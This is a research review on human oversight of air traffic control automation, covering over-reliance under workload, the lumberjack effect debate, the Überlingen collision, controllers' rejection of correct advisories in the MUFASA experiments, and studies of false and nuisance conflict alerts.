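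An FAA experiment in traffic flow management found that having time to check a tool's advice also matters. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 volunteers with no experience of this work to reroute aircraft around severe weather. For each aircraft, participants had to find the best of six routes, weighing the weather, the delay to the flight, and congestion in their own airspace and the neighbouring centre's. They could test a route's likely effects before choosing it. In most scenarios, a tool recommended one or more routes. The researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were and how busy participants were with two other tasks, watching the airspace and handling entries in a log.

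An unreliable tool did little harm when workload was low, because the participants had time to compare the alternatives themselves. When workload was high, they relied more on the tool, and bad recommendations lowered their scores. This is a problem for tools meant to help people through busy periods, because that is when people are least able to check them.

Half of the participants had received extra training in how the tool produced its recommendations and when they could trust it. This training made no difference in scenarios without the tool or when workload was low, but the trained group did better under high workload. Knowing when the tool was likely to be wrong probably helped them decide which recommendations to check.

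The experiment measured the quality of the chosen routes, not how often people followed bad advice. All 16 participants were novices, who may be more inclined than professionals to defer to a tool, and only eight received the extra training. Woroch and colleagues compared only a low and a high level of reliability, so they could not determine how reliable a tool needs to be.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

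In the 1990s, the National Research Council's panel advised against a high degree of automation for risky decisions, partly because of what might happen if the automation failed. Psychologists later generalized this concern into the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. They claim that a higher degree of automation improves people's performance and reduces their workload while it works, but that people perform worse when it fails than they would if a less automated aid failed. The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness as the machine takes over more of the task.

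The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which combined 18 earlier studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the selection criteria. Each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task, along with either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after failures and poorer awareness. In the 2021 talk, Wickens called the effect on awareness weak but significant, and noted that a correlation does not prove that the loss of awareness caused the poorer response to failures.

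A robotics experiment illustrates the pattern. As Wickens describes it, participants at the University of Michigan steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. One version of the automation drew a line showing the path to follow, and the other also steered the arm along it. After practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly, it used wrong coordinates in the seventh, and the line led into a table. Automatic steering gave the best results when the path was correct, but it led to the most collisions and near-collisions when the path was wrong. The line alone helped less in normal use and did little harm when it was wrong.

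Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, objected that the evidence for the lumberjack model came mostly from simple tasks and might not apply to complex work. They tested the model in a full nuclear power plant simulator, where licensed crews performed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the model predicts, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already asked, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, why design guidance still relied so heavily on a model of questionable predictive value.

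Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack claim. Their most important point is that the computer guiding the crews through their procedures kept working, and the failure was in the plant itself, where a valve did not close. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack claim is about what happens when the aid breaks down or gives wrong instructions, which the crews never faced.

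They also criticised the measurements. The awareness test asked crews how important various readings were at a given moment. Someone who knows the plant well can answer that without knowing the readings. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal operation offset any losses after a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a real difference. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment on complacency had the same weakness.

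The crews reported feeling more out of touch with the process at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight. The reports are modest support at best, since the controllers in Willems and Truitt's study did not notice their own loss of awareness.

The reply shows that the nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect, but it does not show that the effect occurs in complex professional work. Wickens and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in such settings, and they called the question open. The experiments with experienced controllers do not settle it either. They found that controllers cope badly when an aid fails, but did not test whether controllers cope worse when the aid does more. Metzger and Parasuraman compared an aid with no aid, and the Singapore experiments did not include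 the failure of a simpler aid for comparison.

Two Australian experiments compared simpler and more automated aids in simulated air traffic control, although the participants were not controllers. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students about an hour of training and practice, then three half-hour scenarios. For half of the students, the aid highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student had to judge which pairs would conflict and deal with them. For the other half, the aid resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids handled the same 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the other six.

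Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the aid missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they caught. The results support the lumberjack claim for speed but not for accuracy. But students with the simpler aid intervened more often between aircraft that were not in conflict, perhaps because the highlighting made harmless pairs look dangerous.

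The other experiment found very different results for the simpler aid. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people with an aid that highlighted conflicts and near-misses, an aid that resolved conflicts, or both. The automation failed only once. The table compares how many people missed that failure, using those who had only the resolving aid as the baseline.

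| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving aid only | Resolving aid | Baseline |
| Both aids | Resolving aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both aids | Both aids | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting aid only | Highlighting aid | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, it helped people notice 23.6 seconds faster that the resolving aid had failed. When the highlighting failed, many more people missed the conflict. Bowden and colleagues concluded that participants had relied too heavily on it to direct their attention. By this measure, losing the highlighting was more dangerous than losing the resolving aid, although the highlighting was the more modest aid. This is the reverse of the lumberjack prediction.

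The number of failures may explain why the two experiments disagree. Griffiths and colleagues' students encountered six failures, and after the first one or two they had good reason to check the aircraft that were not highlighted. Bowden and colleagues' participants had no such warning. If this explanation is right, Bowden and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to a working control room, where an aid may go for months without an obvious error. However, both experiments used people with little training, who had not yet formed a professional's habit of scanning.

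Highlighting may also be riskier than it looks because it seems to leave the decision with the person. People with the highlighting aid stayed busy and involved, judging every highlighted pair and resolving every conflict by hand, but they let the software determine which aircraft they looked at. The nominal degree of automation may therefore matter less than whether the person still searches for problems the machine has not reported.

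These results also bear on the common idea of adding a second automated check. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, the second aid helped when it kept working but did harm when it failed along with the first. In practice, a tool that highlights conflicts and one that resolves them may use the same radar tracks and flight plans, so one wrong entry could cause errors in both. If the two aids agree because they share bad data, the second adds little protection.

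### Busy, idle and tired controllers

In the traffic flow experiment, high workload made bad recommendations more harmful. Griffiths and colleagues found something similar when they asked their students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of catching a conflict the aid had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4.

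Students were more likely to catch the automation's failures when they trusted it more than they usually did. Each additional point of trust multiplied the odds by 1.36. An earlier study by the same group had found that people responded more slowly to failures of the more automated aid as their trust rose, but this result did not replicate. One possible explanation is that students reported more trust when they had learned to predict what the aid would do, including where it would fail. Whatever the reason, a trust questionnaire would be a poor way to identify overseers who have stopped checking.

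If overload is the problem, automating routine work might help by giving controllers more time to look for conflicts. Claudatos (2018) examined this in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, using data from an existing simulation. Eight retired controllers worked at current traffic levels and with about 20 percent more aircraft. In some runs, software took over routine tasks such as handing aircraft to the next sector, but the controllers always had to find conflicts themselves. The study measured how long before a loss of separation they detected each conflict.

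More traffic raised workload. It also made conflict detection significantly worse, but only when the controllers did the routine tasks themselves, so automating those tasks seems to have partly protected them. Yet the controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when traffic was lighter and the software was helping them. Claudatos suggested that they may have had too little to do.

The simulation had only eight participants, so that slowdown could easily be chance, and no automation failed during it. Still, the slowdown is a reason to doubt that relieving controllers of other work will necessarily improve their search for conflicts. Even a dull handoff makes the controller look at an aircraft that might otherwise get no attention.

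Controllers also miss conflicts when they work without automation. Galster and colleagues (2001), as summarised by Claudatos, found that controllers missed more conflicts, and noticed others later, when simulated traffic was heavy. A fair test of an aid therefore has to include people doing the same work by hand in the same traffic. Otherwise, researchers may blame the aid for misses that would have happened anyway.

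### Überlingen: an alert that was switched off

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The control centre in Zurich was handling both aircraft while maintenance work had degraded several of its systems. According to the accident database Aviation Safety Network, the radar was running in a fallback mode that no longer displayed the visual conflict alert. The alert could still sound, but the controller apparently did not know about all the lost functions.

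The controller was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a training account of the accident, describes how an unexpected late arrival at a nearby airport made the controller keep moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. The main telephone system was also down for maintenance, and its backup was faulty. A controller at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert for the two aircraft and called Zurich three times, starting 48 seconds before the collision, but could not get through.

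The Zurich controller noticed the danger without a warning from the centre's system and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. The system's audible alert sounded 11 seconds later. By then the cockpit collision avoidance systems had issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's, so both aircraft descended.

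The controller was working two screens alone and had little time to search for conflicts. Nothing suggests that the controller had stopped searching because of trust in the alert, so it would be wrong to call this complacency. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, named two immediate causes: air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of their collision avoidance system. It identified inadequate staffing and contradictory rules about the cockpit system as underlying causes. A visual alert might not have saved the aircraft, because the controller might have been looking at the other screen when it appeared.

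The accident does show how dangerous it is when an aid is off and its user does not know. A screen without alerts normally means that the software has found no conflict. When the alert is off, the screen looks the same, but the lack of alerts no longer indicates a lack of conflicts. In the earlier calculation, the aid's miss rate would rise from 2 percent to 100 percent, and a controller who looked only when it gave an alert would miss every conflict. A controller who knows that the alert is off can search more thoroughly, ask for help or accept less traffic.

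The Zurich centre had raised the separation minimum from 5 nautical miles to 7 to allow for the degraded radar. A larger minimum gives a controller more room for error only after someone has noticed that two aircraft are converging, so it did not replace the lost warning.

The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, had working automation and correct advice for the last 36 seconds. The copilot pointed out twice that the advice was to climb. The first time, the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down.

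## Why do controllers reject correct advice?

The Tupolev's crew rejected correct automated advice while a controller was telling them to do the opposite. Controllers also reject correct advice, often when nobody is contradicting it, and researchers have documented this about as well as over-reliance. In *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Westin (2017) notes that over the past decades controllers have rejected several aids for detecting and solving conflicts, or used them in ways the designers did not intend.

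Controllers sometimes had good reason to reject the aids' advice, because the aids' predictions were poor. But a conflict usually has several safe solutions, and a controller may dislike a good one simply because they would have chosen another. Westin and two colleagues tested this explanation in a European research project called MUFASA.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Most handled cruising traffic or were finishing their training for it, and they had 2.5 years of experience on average. In the first week they solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, each with one conflict planted by the researchers. All aircraft flew at the same height, so controllers could only turn them or change their speed. The researchers repeated each traffic situation four times, rotating it on the screen and renaming the waypoints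 so that controllers wouldn't recognise it.

Two weeks later the same controllers worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser, though no such software existed. Half of the resolution advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's safe but different solution, such as moving the other aircraft or using a turn in the other direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

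| Resolution advisories | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| All advisories in heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| All advisories in light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers rejected about a third of the 512 advisories, although every one would have solved the conflict. They clearly preferred their own solutions, and the difference in acceptance is too large to put down to chance. Yet they also rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that replayed their own work. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page, puts the number at 61.)

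The instructions explain some of these rejections. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. They also encouraged controllers to find solutions they preferred, so rejecting a safe advisory for another safe solution was not a mistake.

Controllers are also less consistent than the experiment assumed. Westin later compared how they had solved the repeated conflicts by hand. They were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to turn one aircraft behind or in front of the other, but not in details, such as whether to turn it left or right and by how much. A replay of one solution could therefore differ from what the same controller wanted two weeks later.

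People may also object to advice because it comes from a machine. Westin cites an experiment by Fuld and colleagues, who also disguised people's own past performance as automation. Participants blamed the supposed machine for errors more readily than they blamed themselves. To test for this bias in air traffic control, Westin gave five experienced controllers advice labelled as coming from either software or another controller. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but the label made no clear difference to what they accepted. With only five participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

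Westin also asked whether controllers reject advice because they do not understand it. Nine trainees used two versions of a display, one of which showed more about how the conflicting aircraft would affect each other. They understood the traffic better with the fuller display, but there was no sign that this changed how much a match with their own style affected their acceptance of advice. They accepted their own solutions only slightly more often than other people's. The fuller display also led them to solve more conflicts by changing speed, so their recorded solutions, which they had worked out on the simpler display, may no longer have represented what they would do. A controller's style depends partly on the display, which makes it harder for a designer to match.

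Controllers may also prefer their own solutions partly because those solutions are better. In the main experiment, some solutions to the planted conflicts were better than others, for instance because they required a shorter detour. If most controllers found the better solution, a colleague's contrasting one would often have been worse. The 18-percentage-point gap between own and borrowed solutions could then partly reflect good judgement about efficiency.

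Traffic levels changed acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution did. Westin's team suspected that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice, and several controllers said that under high workload they felt driven by the display and cut short their own assessment. Busy participants also relied more on the tool in the FAA's traffic flow experiment. A rise in acceptance during an organisation's busiest hours therefore does not prove that people have come to value the advice more.

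### The benefits and costs of matching the controller

Strategic conformance is the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the person's. It covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but the controller sees only the solution and has to infer the reasoning. Suppose two aircraft at the same height and speed are on tracks that cross at a right angle. A controller can turn the first behind the second, turn the second behind the first, or turn both slightly. A controller who always turns one aircraft well behind the other can largely stop watching the pair. Software that minimises the total detour might turn both, which is also safe but leaves the controller with two aircraft to watch.

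Earlier designers had tried to match controllers as a group. The Controller Resolution Assistant, developed by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, drew on a library of controllers' strategies and offered a ranked list of about four solutions. Controllers in small trials liked it overall, but spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred and sometimes doubted that a suggestion would work. Preferences also varied by place. Controllers in Lisbon tended to turn aircraft, while those in Malmö tended to change the aircraft's altitude.

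Matching advice to the individual should make it quicker to judge, but the closer it comes to what the person would have done anyway, the less it adds. Westin cites arguments by Kirwan and Flynn, who worked on the Eurocontrol tool. They expected controllers to understand familiar solutions quickly and to notice more easily when something was wrong. But they also observed that software modelled on controllers might offer no advantage over them and would repeat their mistakes.

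Suppose a controller's own solution would be unsafe in 2 conflicts out of 100. An adviser that imitates the controller perfectly would suggest the same unsafe solutions, so the controller would see only agreement. An independent adviser with the same error rate would nearly always suggest a safe solution in those two cases, giving the controller a reason to look again.

An adviser's independence can also make controllers more likely to reject its correct advice. Suppose an independent adviser disagrees with a controller in 44 conflicts. In 40 of them its solution is different but equally safe, in two the adviser is wrong, and in only two the controller is wrong. A controller who has learned that most disagreements are between equally safe solutions will be tempted to dismiss those last two along with the rest.

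A designer could ease this dilemma by having the software first work out which solutions are safe, using data and calculations that do not depend on the controller's judgement, and then suggest the safe one that the controller would probably like best. In the example, this would remove the 40 disagreements about taste and leave the four that matter. MUFASA cannot show whether this would work, because all of its advice was safe.

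Westin sees strategic conformance mainly as a way to get controllers to accept a new aid, and warns that it can raise trust regardless of how well the aid performs. It may also work badly for teams, because the two controllers in a sector need to predict each other's solutions, and an aid that reinforces personal habits could make that harder.

### Where controllers draw the line

Controllers may also reject an aid because it takes decisions away from them. In a doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point" between no automation and full automation at which controllers begin to resist. In a first study, controllers began to resist when the tool took the decision from them. Trust, job satisfaction and other traditional predictors explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in their willingness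 to accept automation. Bekier later found the same tipping point in people who were not controllers, so the desire to protect a profession cannot be the whole explanation.

For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers, with an average of 15 years' experience, at one central European air traffic provider. When asked what motivated them, the controllers most often named radar work, including finding and solving conflicts. Their most common complaint was having no traffic. An aid that solves conflicts would take away the work they like most and leave them with less to do.

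All 20 also said that automation could not do the core tasks better than people, but this deserves little weight because Bekier and colleagues acknowledged that the question was leading. When the 20 named features they would insist on in a new system, about half of their answers concerned ease of use, and only a quarter concerned accuracy, reliability and similar qualities.

Later surveys in other countries had similar results. Langford, Kille and colleagues (2022) found that current and former Australian controllers were more willing to accept tools that assisted them than tools that took over their decisions. *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022) surveyed 113 Swedish controllers. One said of the existing systems, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work." The controllers expected more automation in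 future, but also more workload, less awareness and less safety.

These opinions, often about tools that nobody has built, may not predict what people do at work. MUFASA could have tested the tipping point in practice, because it used two levels of automation. In some runs the software carried out its advice only if the controller approved, and in others it went ahead after 15 seconds unless the controller objected. Acceptance did not differ, but the controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so the two versions were nearly the same in use.

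Control rooms provide little direct evidence about rejected solutions, because their tools rarely suggest any. The best-documented case of under-use therefore concerns a prediction tool, the User Request Evaluation Tool, which American centres introduced to detect conflicts early. Westin cites Bolic, who studied its adoption and concluded that controllers rejected it in conflict situations because it did not fit how they managed conflicts. Controllers found it too slow, since it often reported conflicts they had already noticed. They used it instead to replace paper flight strips and to change routes.

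Controllers used this tool often but ignored the function it was built for, so a measure of how often they used it would have made it look successful. The tool's timing also illustrates a problem for any adviser. Advice is redundant once the controller has decided, but it is easier to accept blindly if it comes before the controller has looked at the problem.

### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

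Controllers who check a tool's advice will sometimes reject advice that later turns out to be right. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how controllers learn, from experience and from colleagues, in which unusual cases a tool needs checking. When in doubt, they compare it with their other tools, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone. Whether they reject too much correct advice depends on how much wrong advice they stop by checking.

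Suppose two controllers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each accepts 900 and rejects 100.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (950)** | The aid helps. Controller A: 895. Controller B: 855 | The benefit of the advice is lost. Controller A: 55. Controller B: 95 |
| **Advice is wrong (50)** | The error gets through. Controller A: 5. Controller B: 45 | The controller stops the error. Controller A: 45. Controller B: 5 |

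Suppose two controllers, A and B, each accept 90 percent of recommendations. Controller A stops nine out of ten errors, while controller B stops one in ten, the same share B would stop by rejecting every tenth recommendation without reading it. To tell them apart, an organisation needs to know what share of wrong advice each controller rejects and what share of right advice each accepts. It cannot calculate these shares from override records unless somebody also determines which recommendations were wrong, including the accepted ones.

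None of the advice in MUFASA was wrong, so it provides evidence only about how controllers respond to correct advice. A controller who rejected many of the colleagues' solutions may have been stubborn, or may have been someone who would catch a dangerous one. The experiments in which aids failed provide evidence about responses to wrong advice. But a person can do well in those cases by distrusting everything, so a fair test has to mix right and wrong advice and score the responses to both.

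The four outcomes also differ in their consequences. In MUFASA, controllers took an average of 6.9 seconds to reject an advisory and 4.7 to accept one, and after rejecting one they still had to carry out their own solution. When there are several minutes to spare, an independent check is worth that small amount of extra time and work. In the last half minute before a collision, as over Überlingen, rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice.

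## Do frequent false alerts make controllers stop responding?

Researchers can study how controllers respond to conflict alerts and minimum safe altitude warnings in real traffic, which they can't do with resolution advisories. Many of these alerts are useless, which raises the fear of alert fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have received many useless alerts respond to the next one more slowly or not at all.

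A false alert warns of a danger that would not have occurred, for instance because one of the aircraft was about to turn away. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rules but gives the controller no useful information, for instance because the controller has already spotted the conflict and the pilot is turning. Better prediction would remove false alerts but do little about nuisance alerts, because those predictions were right.

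### Where to set the threshold

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an FAA study, describes the logic that the various alert systems share. The computer projects each aircraft's path forward over a fixed look-ahead time. If the projected distance between two aircraft falls below a set minimum at any point in that period, the alert comes on. The look-ahead time has to be long enough for the controller to turn to the right part of the screen, read the altitudes, decide what to do and speak to the pilot, and then for the pilot to act and the aircraft to move.

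A longer look-ahead gives people more time to respond but produces more false alerts. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards the same point from opposite directions, and one is due to turn away in 12 seconds. Software that projects only their present tracks will raise an alert, even though the turn will keep them apart. A shorter look-ahead would avoid this false alert but leave less time to respond if the aircraft didn't turn.

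Missing a collision is far worse than prompting an unnecessary glance, so designers set the alert threshold low. Dangerous pairs of aircraft are also very rare, so even a low false-alert rate can make most alerts false. Suppose that 2 of every 10,000 pairs are dangerous and the detector catches 99 percent of those. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless pairs, it will raise about ten false alerts for every two true ones, so only about one alert in six will be true. With a false-alert rate of 0.01 percent, about two in three will be true.

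The table shows the same invented detector over a million pairs, 200 of them dangerous, and adds a version with a higher threshold.

| Detector | Dangerous pairs caught | Dangerous pairs missed | False alerts | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, false-alert rate 0.1% | 198 | 2 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Catches 99%, false-alert rate 0.01% | 198 | 2 | 100 | 66% |
| Catches 90%, false-alert rate 0.01% | 180 | 20 | 100 | 64% |

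Engineers need better information, such as more accurate tracks or pilots' intended turns, to get from the first row to the second. If they only raise the threshold, they get something like the third row, with 900 fewer false alerts but 18 more missed dangers. A controller who sees only the alerts could hardly tell the second and third detectors apart.

### What controllers did with 607 conflict alerts

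The FAA commissioned the 2007 study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna early in 2006, in which controllers seemed to have missed an alert or not responded to it properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues first collected about a week of data from 22 facilities. Alerts were extremely common. In the 14 busiest hours of the week, the Atlanta en route centre logged 4,911 conflict alerts, about one every ten seconds across all its sectors.

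The researchers could not examine all of these, so they picked a few sectors and hours at each facility and matched the alerts with recordings of the controllers' radio and telephone calls. This left 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. They counted any call to a pilot or another controller that dealt with the danger as a response, even if it came before the alert. "Terminal" in the table means the towers and approach facilities that handle traffic near airports.

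| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, terminal | Altitude warnings, en route | Altitude warnings, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| Share with no response | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Share judged unnecessary | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term at the time for a controller letting aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In many cases, controllers were right not to respond. Military aircraft, training flights and helicopters often fly close together or low by prior arrangement, which the software does not take into account. Such flights made up 52 percent of the aircraft in the en route conflict alerts and 85 percent of those in the en route altitude warnings. Many other alerts ended before a controller could have acted on them. A radio exchange takes about 11 seconds,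 and an aircraft takes about another 11 to start a climb, but in a wider sample of alerts, 31 percent of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less.

When controllers did respond, they usually did so before the alert came on. This was true for 67 percent of the 394 aircraft that received a response in connection with a conflict alert. For altitude warnings, the share was 68 percent. Controllers were evidently checking the traffic themselves rather than waiting for the software.

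The estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were unnecessary follows from these two findings. In the en route centres, 62 percent of conflict alerts got no response. If controllers had already acted in two-thirds of the remaining 38 percent, that adds about 25 points, making 87 percent. The same calculation for terminal facilities gives 81 percent. A shorter paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), gives 62 percent for en route centres and 44 percent for terminal facilities, but these figures count only the alerts that got no response.

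Even the lower figures are probably too high for an average day. For each facility, the researchers chose the sector and hour with the most alerts, where something was likely to be setting off useless alerts repeatedly. They also counted every unanswered alert as useless, but an alert may be useful if it makes a controller check a pair of aircraft and correctly decide to leave them alone. An alert may also have helped even when the controller first responded before it. Controllers often went back to a pilot to check that he or she had seen the other aircraft, and 56 of the 133 first follow-ups of this kind came after the alert.

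When controllers acted only after a conflict alert, their median delay was 78 seconds for giving the pilot information about the other aircraft and 88 seconds for issuing an instruction that might have resolved the conflict. Alert fatigue could explain these delays, but controllers may also have looked at once, seen that there was time, and waited to see whether the conflict would resolve itself. In three urgent cases, the instruction was clearly a direct response to the alert, for instance because the controller told the pilot to hurry, and the median delay was 4 seconds. Three cases prove little, but they fit the second explanation better and suggest that controllers were sorting the alerts rather than ignoring them.

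Allendoerfer and colleagues were harsher about the alerts. Citing research from other fields, they wrote that people do better without an aid whose reliability is below 70 percent, and concluded that the alerts would have to improve dramatically before one could say they significantly helped safety. This comparison is doubtful because "reliability" can mean either the share of all cases an aid judges correctly or the share of its alerts that are true. The first detector in the table of invented numbers is right about 99.9 percent of all pairs, but only one in six of its alerts is true. If the 70 percent limit refers to all cases, that detector is well above it. And an alert that is right one time in six may still be well worth a few seconds' look, because ignoring a true one could lead to a collision.

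### Two studies and two recommendations

The FAA team did not measure whether useless alerts made controllers worse at answering real ones. They inferred it from other fields, where the evidence is stronger. One study they cite found that anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of alarms in operating theatres. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an experiment in which student pilots complied with alerts less as false ones became more frequent. Like the controllers' unanswered alerts, the hospital figure is weak evidence of alert fatigue, because a low response rate may be entirely sensible when most alarms need no response. To detect alert fatigue, researchers have to measure responses to true alerts separately.

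In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts in en route centres. They sorted the alerts into true and false, and checked whether and when the aircraft changed course or height. Of the alerts, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent across centres. If false alerts cause alert fatigue, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should have missed more of the true ones or responded to them later.

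Frequent false alerts did not make controllers stop responding. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that the extra ones were true alerts, and controllers did not take longer to respond. Here too, controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), gives slightly different totals (497 alerts at five facilities, 47 percent of them false) and the same conclusion.

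This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it is reassuring, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true, or roughly 54 per centre. Most of these would not have tested whether the controller responded to the warning, because the controller had often acted already. A comparison between five centres also cannot separate the effect of false alerts from other differences between them, such as traffic and staffing. Finally, no centre had a really low rate of false alerts. If controllers become jaded once a quarter of alerts are false, all five groups would have been jaded and the comparison would show no difference.

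However, when a conflict was hard to picture from the display, controllers relied on the alert system more and complied with it less. In this research, relying on an alert means taking its silence as a sign that all is well, and complying means acting when it comes on. So controllers were more inclined to wait for the alert when they were least able to find the conflict themselves, and then less inclined to act on it. Perhaps they could not see from the display why the alert was right.

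The two studies may share data, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation that controllers act before the alert. The FAA report covers five en route centres, and Wickens and colleagues also studied five facilities. The FAA report's acknowledgements also list Wickens for comments on its data analyses. The samples differ, since the FAA team had voice recordings for only 231 en route conflict alerts, but they could both come from the same data collection.

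The figures of 45 percent false and 87 percent unnecessary are compatible, because a true alert is still unnecessary if the controller has already dealt with the conflict. If 45 percent of alerts are false and controllers have already acted in two-thirds of the rest, about 82 percent are unnecessary, which is close to the FAA team's range. This is only a rough check, because the two-thirds figure comes from the FAA team's sample and not from Wickens's true alerts. The teams also recognised responses differently. In the FAA study, more than 90 percent of the aircraft that got a response received information about nearby traffic, and only about a third received an instruction. Information alone doesn't show on a radar track unless the pilot manoeuvres.

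The two teams made different recommendations. Allendoerfer's FAA team wanted the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, through better algorithms, alerts graded by urgency and better ways to suppress them. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the algorithms, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to picture. They had looked for signs that useless alerts made controllers neglect true ones and found none, while Allendoerfer's team had examined whether the alerts were informative and found that most were not.

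The FAA team's recommendation for fewer alerts doesn't depend on a cry-wolf effect, because useless alerts also interrupt people. The busy en route sectors they sampled had 299 conflict alerts in 16 hours, or about 19 an hour. If each takes five seconds to check, as one predicted conflict did in the Swedish eye-tracking recordings, checking them takes only about a minute and a half per hour. But the controller also has to break off another task about every three minutes, and then needs time to pick it up again. A controller who was about to call a pilot may forget to. Neither study measured the harm from these interruptions, so this part of the case for fewer alerts is plausible but untested.

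False alerts may fatigue controllers in towers and approach facilities even though they don't in en route centres. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, note that the current en route system uses only visual signals, while the other facilities also have audible ones. A useless noise is harder to tolerate than a useless flashing label. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that accident investigators in the 1990s found that someone at a facility had muffled the altitude warning speaker with paper and masking tape.

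### When nearly every alert is false

The American centres had a mixture of true and false alerts. In upper airspace over West Africa, there was almost no mixture. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a study from Cranfield University, went through all 315 conflict alerts that one system recorded between January and November 2023. Three controllers checked how many aircraft each alert really involved and how far apart they were. They judged 313 of the 315 false, which is 99.4 percent. (The paper prints 99.9 percent in one place and 99.99 in another, but neither matches its counts.)

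Most of these false alerts occurred because the system showed one aircraft as two. It combined radar with position reports broadcast by the aircraft, and when the two sources did not line up, it displayed a duplicate. In 229 cases, the software found a conflict between an aircraft and its own duplicate, and in another 29, between two duplicates. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart.

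Diack and colleagues attribute those 55 alerts to controllers, who sometimes closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to handle. Without the record, the software could raise an alert against incoming traffic even though the two aircraft were 1,000 feet apart. This habit created extra work elsewhere and lowered the share of alerts that were correct.

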